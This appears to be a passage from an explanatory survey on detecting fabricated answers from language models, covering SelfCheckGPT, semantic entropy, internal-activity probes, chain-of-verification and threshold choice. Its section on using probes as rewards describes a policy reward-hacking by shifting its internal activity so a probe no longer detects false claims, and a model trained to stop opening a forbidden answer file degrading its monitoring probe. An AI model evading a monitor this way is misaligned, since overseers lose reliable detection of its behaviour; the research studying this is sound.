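Each search takes time, and the model has to process everything it retrieves. If a search returns five passages of 200 tokens each, 22 searches add 22,000 tokens to a question that may need a one-line answer. More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. On HalluHard's legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 28.8% of the time at its low reasoning setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout.

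Checking citations can take more work than producing them. Fan and colleagues' two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and check the claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the papers first. Few users will do that, so a list of sources may reassure them more than it should. An automated check is much cheaper. The searches for judging ten answers cost about 11 cents, and running the judge model costs extra.

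Some questions have no source that answers them. Nobody may ever have published a private person's birthday, and no document can establish who will win next year's election. A model should abstain on the birthday and give the election forecast as a probability. Sometimes good sources disagree, as when two medical bodies recommend different treatments. A model that cites only one of them can quote it accurately and still leave the reader unaware of the disagreement.

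## Checking answers for signs of fabrication

A system can also check an answer after the model writes it and before anyone relies on it. Some checks compare the answer with a source. Others look for signs that the model was guessing, so they can be used even when no document covers the question.

### Comparing several answers

A model that has learned someone's birthday will usually give the same date every time, while invented dates tend to vary. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA relies on this difference. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the idea to whole passages.

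SelfCheckGPT used GPT-3 to write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. For every sentence in the original passage, ChatGPT checked whether each of the 20 versions supported it. The sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it. If 15 of the 20 don't, the sentence scores 0.75 and is probably invented.

When SelfCheckGPT flagged a sentence as containing an error, it was right 93.4% of the time, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Flags based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5% at best. Random flags would have been right 73% of the time, because human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. Some of GPT-3's passages were entirely made up, which made the task easier. When the researchers left those out and looked only for wholly invented sentences, SelfCheckGPT's flags were right 53.2% of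 the time, against 29.7% for random ones.

Checking a passage takes 20 extra passages and, since the passages averaged eight sentences, about 160 comparisons. With four extra passages instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Comparing short answers requires a way to recognise that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simplest version, where *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*,

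$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and the answers fall into groups of five, three and two. The three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, which add up to an entropy of 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on six models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, because it counts different wordings of the same answer as disagreement.

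The grouping can also make mistakes. Llama 2 sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" as the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. The method put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can also depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. Their method instead lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

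### Errors that repeat

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, but not a misconception that the model has learned and repeats every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on errors that a model repeats across samples. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores largely follow from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed.

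In their comparison of model sizes, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. If newer models follow the same pattern, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A second model can help catch errors because different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *SAC3* (2023) rephrases the question and also puts it to another model. In its example, one answer wrongly states that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 19, while the second model correctly answers that it is prime. A second model is less likely to catch a misconception that is common in both models' training data.

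### Asking the model how sure it is

A simpler check is Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Tan and colleagues found that P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors and between 0.67 and 0.85 on varying ones. It is therefore worse than semantic entropy at detecting varying errors but usually better at detecting self-consistent ones. When Farquhar and colleagues showed each model ten of its own answers before asking whether an answer was true, P(True) scored 0.698 on average.

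A prompt can also tell the model in advance to mark any claim it isn't sure of. This can work well, as it did in the test with missing prices. But an overconfident model may mark too few claims, so a developer should first check its calibration on questions with known answers.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones suggest that these numbers contain information useful for detecting fabrication. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

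The researchers first needed labelled examples. Several open models wrote detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and citations and searched the web for evidence. An item counted as fabricated if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information. A person who checked 50 items agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

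For each token, the simplest probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where **h** is the list of numbers at a layer near the end of the model, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. An item's score is the highest *p* among its tokens, since in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. A stronger version also trains small add-ons to the model's own layers, called adapters. These can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a KL penalty to limit the change.

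The table shows AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. The training data included long factual answers and trivia, but not the medical or maths tests.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The maths result is surprising because a wrong solution need not contain an invented name, so the probe must respond to something broader. When a model read another model's text, its probe usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text, so a probe doesn't just detect the writer's uncertainty. Probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long ones.

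The simple probe takes almost no extra compute to run because it uses numbers the model calculates anyway. Most of the effort goes into labelling the training data.

Probes are still not very reliable. In long factual answers, the best probe caught 72% of fabricated items when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. The probe can also miss a false claim that links two real names. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping Llama whenever a token's score passed a threshold, but thresholds low enough to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't ready for practical use.

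Self-consistent errors are also harder for probes to detect. Tan and colleagues' probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied. Adding a probe on a second model raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

### Using a probe as a reward

Looking up every claim during training is expensive, but a probe could provide a reward for less money. Prasad, Watts and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to label Gemma's claims and its attempts to correct them, then trained probes to predict those labels.

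During training, one pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. The policy then has to maintain, retract or correct each one, and other probes score its retractions and corrections. Computing these rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with search would have cost $344,064.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly through the checks that run while the trained model is answering. The trained model alone hallucinated 10% less than the original while making about the same number of claims. Another 35 points came from fewer errors in the text that followed inserted corrections, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Even without training, Gemma hallucinated roughly 30% less when the system flagged its claims and inserted corrections. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic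 mistakes in its labels could have affected both the training and the test.

When the researchers had Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10 and picked the best of 256, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when they used the probes to pick. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses internal signals as a reward, in a system that retrieves documents.

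Training a policy against a probe risks making the probe unreliable. The policy can improve its probe score by writing fewer false claims, but also by changing its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects them. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activity the policy can't change. The policy could still learn to write text that the frozen copy's probes score too highly, much as it can exploit an ordinary reward model. They saw no sign of this, but warn that it might appear with longer training.

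Experiments on other behaviours show that the way a probe is used in training strongly affects whether it stays accurate. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve number puzzles and penalised it when a probe detected that it was opening a forbidden file containing the answer. When the training algorithm could adjust the model's internal activity directly to lower the probe's score, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% (guessing gets 50%). When the score affected only the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, training against a fixed probe shifted the model's internal activity past the probe's threshold, but most of the model's output stayed harmful.

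Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe only to choose the preferred answer in each pair for DPO. The probe still detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.977 after training, though they ran the experiment once, on a small model.

A spoiled probe can usually be replaced. Fel and colleagues trained a new one on the altered model and got back to 97–98% accuracy. For hallucination, a new probe would probably require paying for another round of labels based on web searches.

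### Verification by the model itself

In chain-of-verification, the model checks its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model writes a draft. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might include Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
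3. It answers each question, in this case with Chicago.
4. It rewrites the draft and leaves out Clinton.

Verification works because a model often answers a direct question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. When Llama 65B listed people by profession and birthplace, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Verification raised the share of right names to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

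Biographies lost less supported content. The average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, while the share that were supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. This works out to a drop of about half in unsupported facts, from 7.3 to 3.5, and only a slight drop in supported ones, from 9.3 to 8.8.

A model checking its own answer is more likely to repeat an error if it can see its draft. On the lists, precision was 29% when the draft was visible during checking and 36% when it was hidden. Questions that contain the claim are also risky. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true, so "Where was she born?" is a better check than "Was she born in New York?"

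Neither precaution helps if the model has learned the wrong fact and repeats it when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification may then confirm the error, particularly in fields such as engineering that depend on detailed, frequently updated information.

### Looking up each claim

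A second model with a search tool can catch such errors by checking an answer claim by claim, as FActScore does. This is slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls.

Checks work better with a reliable source. When Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3's passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of 20 further samples, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. But Claude had web access when it labelled the passages with planted errors, and it still missed about a fifth of them.

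### Choosing a threshold

Most of these detectors produce a score, so someone has to decide how high it must be before the system flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more good answers.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10% are false. A detector catches 70% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. These rates are close to the best probe's performance on individual items in long answers. The table also shows what happens if only 1% of the answers are false.

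| | 10% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 70 of 100 | 7 of 10 |
| Good answers flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of flagged answers that are false | 44% | 7% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are false | 3.6% | 0.3% |

In the first case, withholding every flagged answer removes 70 errors and 90 good answers, which is worthwhile if a false answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. In the second case, it removes 7 errors and 99 good answers, so the harm would have to be more than about 14 times the good. The same detector becomes less useful as the model improves, unless the developer raises the threshold or the remaining errors are very serious.

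Longer answers are more likely to trigger false alarms. If a detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each correct name or date, an answer with 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. Marking the doubtful items therefore makes more sense than withholding the whole answer.

A system can also use a detector that needs little compute to decide which answers should get a more compute-intensive check. Prasad and colleagues suggest something similar for rewards, with a more compute-intensive verifier taking over when the probe is unsure. In the first case above, the system would send only the 160 flagged answers to a checker with web search. If that checker performed as well as Claude did on the planted errors, it would reject about 56 of the 70 false answers and 14 of the 90 good ones. Users would lose 14 good answers instead of 90, but 44 false answers would reach them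 instead of 30, made up of the 30 that the detector missed and 14 that the checker accepted.
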